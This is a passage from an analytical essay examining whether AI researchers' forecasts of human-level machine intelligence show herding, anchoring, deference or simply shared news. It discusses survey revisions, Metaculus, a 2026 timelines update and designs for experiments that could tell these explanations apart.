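Some of them described social pressure. A PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At the companies, leaders encourage staff to discuss it. Such pressure resembles the concern for reputation in theories of herding, but it affects what people say at work under their own names. It would affect answers to a confidential survey only if it also changed what people believe, perhaps because those who never discuss a subject don't think much about it.

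Colleagues can also agree without influencing each other. Participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies, so some of the agreement comes from who chooses to work there. Company staff have also seen the systems improve first-hand. The sceptical participants added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

The interviews can't show which of these matters most. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, 10 of them through personal contacts or recommendations, and Field and colleagues don't claim that the sample is representative. Some participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion. That seems at odds with the early dates that Asian-educated researchers give for HLMI in surveys, but both could be true, since many of those researchers work elsewhere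 and HLMI could arrive without an intelligence explosion.

### What moved the dates after 2022

The thirteen-year shift in forecasts between the surveys before and after ChatGPT's launch is the best evidence of a common influence on researchers. It counts as herding only if researchers changed their forecasts more than the news justified because they knew others were changing theirs.

Respondents don't seem to have anchored strongly on well-known numbers. According to Portfolio, the surveys' most quoted result is the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Strong anchoring on the published 5% would have kept the median there, but because people favor round percentages, a modest change of opinion could have caused the increase.

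An earlier comparison looks more like anchoring. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the forecast date for human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2019, while the dates for 13 of 18 narrower milestones moved earlier. The date for the Putnam mathematics competition moved by 29 years. Researchers were more likely to have seen the date for human-level AI than the one for the Putnam, so familiarity with that date could have kept their forecasts close to it. But not all of the tests found a significant difference in the narrower milestones.

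Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the well-known date moved much further than the dates for narrower milestones. A single theory about familiar numbers can't easily explain both periods. Researchers may not connect the two kinds of forecast. In the 2019 survey, people who expected human-level AI early didn't give significantly earlier dates for the narrower milestones.

#### Do the revisions predict each other?

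If forecasters use all the available information, one revision shouldn't help to predict the next. The headline dates for HLMI were 2061, 2060, 2047 and 2042, so the three revisions moved the date earlier by 1, 13 and 5 years. Slow updating would produce this pattern, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would still go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

Three revisions also give only two pairs of consecutive revisions, 1 year followed by 13 and 13 followed by 5. A straight line through those two points has a slope of −0.67, which would mean that researchers overreact to news. If an analyst assumes that revisions average zero in the long run, and therefore makes the line pass through the origin, the slope is +0.46, which would mean that researchers react too slowly.

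Different people answered each survey, so part of each apparent revision may come from a change in the sample. The gaps between surveys also varied, from six years to just over one.

Two very different accounts fit the last three dates equally well:

- Researchers reported their current views each time. After ChatGPT, those views moved from 2060 to 2047, and another year of progress moved them to 2042.
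- Researchers' views moved all the way to 2039 after ChatGPT and then stayed there. But their answers gave 38% of the weight to the previous headline date. This produces 0.62 × 2039 + 0.38 × 2060 = 2047 in 2023, and 0.62 × 2039 + 0.38 × 2047 = 2042 in 2024.

If there were no further news, the date in the next survey would be 2042 under the first account and 2040 under the second. Rounding and changes in method have moved these dates by that much in the past. AI has also changed so much since December 2024 that the next date will probably move for other reasons.

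#### News, slowness or imitation

Even if the second account is right, the old date could have influenced the answers in two ways. Researchers may have been slow to revise their own opinions, or they may have given too much weight to a date they had read. The table shows the predictions of both explanations and of a simpler one, that everyone responded to the same news.

| | Shared news | Slow updating | Imitation of a published date |
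|---|---|---|---|
| Next survey, if nothing new happens | Same date | Moves further the same way | Moves further the same way |
| People who don't know the published date | Answer like those who do | Answer like those who do | Answer further from it |
| Milestones with no well-known date | Move as far as the news justifies | Move too little | Move as far as the news justifies |
| Showing the old date to a random half | Little effect | Little effect | Pulls their answers towards it |

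The headline dates are relevant only to the first row, where slow updating and imitation predict the same result. All three could also be happening at once. A researcher might see ChatGPT, revise her opinion less than she should, and then move her answer a little closer to a date she remembers.

### Where forecasters can see each other

On Metaculus, users can usually see the community's median forecast and revise their own. The site has often hidden the median when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones too much. No published experiment seems to show how displaying the median affects forecasts about AI. Comparing forecasts made before it appears with those made after wouldn't isolate the display's effect, because the later forecasters have also seen more recent news.

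The closest evidence comes from Estimize, where hiding other people's earnings forecasts improved the consensus. The same might be true on Metaculus, but people who forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) get no quick results from which to learn how much to trust the median.

Experts can see each other's reasoning and still disagree. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an Australian press account, describes a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts saw their peers' reasoning. When they named their top three concerns from a list of 24 risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Random selection would have given each risk about 12.5%. The study covered risks, not dates, and we can't tell from the final answers alone how much the experts had converged.

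#### Borrowed dates

People who work on AI safety often rely on someone else's forecast, a practice they call deference. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who give dates have worked them out for themselves. They may become overconfident by treating each other's dates as independent when all of them come from the same ten or so people.

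Suppose 90 people each repeat the date given by one of ten forecasters, whose errors are independent and equally large. If nine people follow each forecaster, the average of all 90 dates is only as accurate as the average of ten independent forecasts. If 45 people follow the same forecaster and five follow each of the others, the accuracy falls to that of about 3.6 independent forecasts.

In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums said whose AI timelines they relied on most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a detailed forecast based on computing power. Anyone could take part, and people with their own views may have been more likely to respond. The forecasters they named may also rely on one another, so there could be fewer independent sources than names. One forum user admitted that even opinions that felt like their own were heavily influenced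 by the dates given by two well-known forecasters.

A forecaster's own impression can differ from her all-things-considered view, which also takes account of what others think. Suppose her own analysis points to 2045, but several people she respects say 2035, so she settles on 2038. She should use 2038 when choosing a career. But a survey that aims to combine separate judgements should record 2045, because other respondents may have listened to the same people.

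The HLMI question doesn't tell respondents which of these to give. Clarke recommends that people make clear which one they are giving, for example by saying that they put their own numbers into someone else's model after half an hour's thought, or that they have no independent view.

### One estimate that moved a whole team

The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish their all-things-considered views, and in November 2026 one piece of evidence shifted all of those views at once. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was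 less than 4%.

They had been forecasting when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They called the report their biggest single source of evidence.

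This is a clear case of shared information, since each of them could have made a similar revision alone after reading METR's report. They also worked together and published a joint article, so they may have influenced each other, but the revision doesn't show that any of them gave a colleague's opinion too much weight.

Their errors are likely to be similar either way. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI's share of the acceleration is still 80%, the factor of 1.7 could range from about 1.2 to 2.5. If METR's estimate is too high, all the authors' dates will tend to be too early.

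Lifland and colleagues also used several simple methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One method extended the recent rate of progress, another extended the trend in how much Anthropic has automated its research, and others relied on workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because several of the methods could be wrong together if the companies' recent experience is misleading in some way.

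### Tests that could tell more

For the narrower milestones, analysts could calculate *S*, which shows whether forecasts tend to miss on the side away from an earlier consensus, but they would need to know when each milestone arrived. Zhang and colleagues made those dates easier to establish by asking when milestones would be "achieved and made public", whereas AI Impacts asks when they will be feasible.

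*S* could still mislead. Suppose the previous survey's date for a milestone was 2030. In the new survey, 100 people give earlier dates and 100 give later ones, and the milestone arrives in 2027. All 100 later dates are too late, and suppose 40 of the earlier dates are before 2027 and so too early. *S* is the average of the two proportions, (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7.

For a single milestone, *S* can't fall below 0.5, because everyone on one side of the old date misses in the direction that raises *S*. It can fall below 0.5 across many milestones, but only if the panel tends to move too little in the right direction. Slow updating would also lower *S*, and the large random errors in researchers' answers could hide the drop by raising *S* again.

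#### Asking the same people again

A panel survey, which questions the same people each time, would distinguish changes in people's forecasts from changes in who responded, but it would need to start with many participants. To check whether one revision predicts the next, researchers need at least three answers from each person. Zhang and colleagues got replies from 24% of the people they contacted again. At that rate, the 2,778 respondents from 2023 would shrink to about 670 in a second survey and 160 in a third.

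People who reply to a repeat survey may also differ from those who don't. In Zhang and colleagues' panel, 14% of those who replied had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues recommend following larger groups for longer. LEAP already surveys the same experts repeatedly, so its organisers could withhold the published results from a random half of them and see whether the other half moves closer to those results.

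#### Asking what colleagues will say

Imitating colleagues requires some idea of what they think. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked experts to predict their own group's median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040. Experts in philosophy, science and social science predicted 33.2%, and the actual median was 35%.

Such accuracy doesn't prove that they knew their colleagues' views. If everyone had assumed that the others agreed with them, the typical prediction would also have been close to the median. *Futures with Digital Minds* raises the more interesting possibility that social or professional pressure discourages experts from expressing short timelines, so that their colleagues underestimate how common those timelines are.

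Analysts running an AI survey could ask researchers for their own HLMI date and their guess at the median, then tell a random half the true median and let everyone revise. If people who had guessed too late a median moved their own dates earlier after learning the true one, their colleagues' opinions would have influenced them. Analysts could also use the guesses to apply the pivoting correction for shared information.

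#### Showing different dates at random

Showing the previous median to a random half of respondents would measure its influence on their answers, but not whether they were anchoring on it or sensibly learning from it. Showing one group an old median and another group a recent one would help to tell these apart, since respondents who are sensibly learning should give the old median less weight.

At the end of 2026, for example, the organisers could tell one group that the 2024 survey gave 2042, tell another that the 2016 survey gave 2061, and tell a third nothing. Suppose the third group's median is 2037, the group that saw 2042 gives 2038, and the group that saw 2061 gives 2042. The two groups that saw a date would each have moved about a fifth of the way towards it. People learning sensibly should have given less weight to the 2016 survey's date, which predates ChatGPT, so this result would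 point to anchoring.

If the answers varied as much as they did in 2023, about 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect the five-year shift. Detecting the one-year shift would require nearly 2,000 people per group, more than AI Impacts analysed in its entire 2024 survey.
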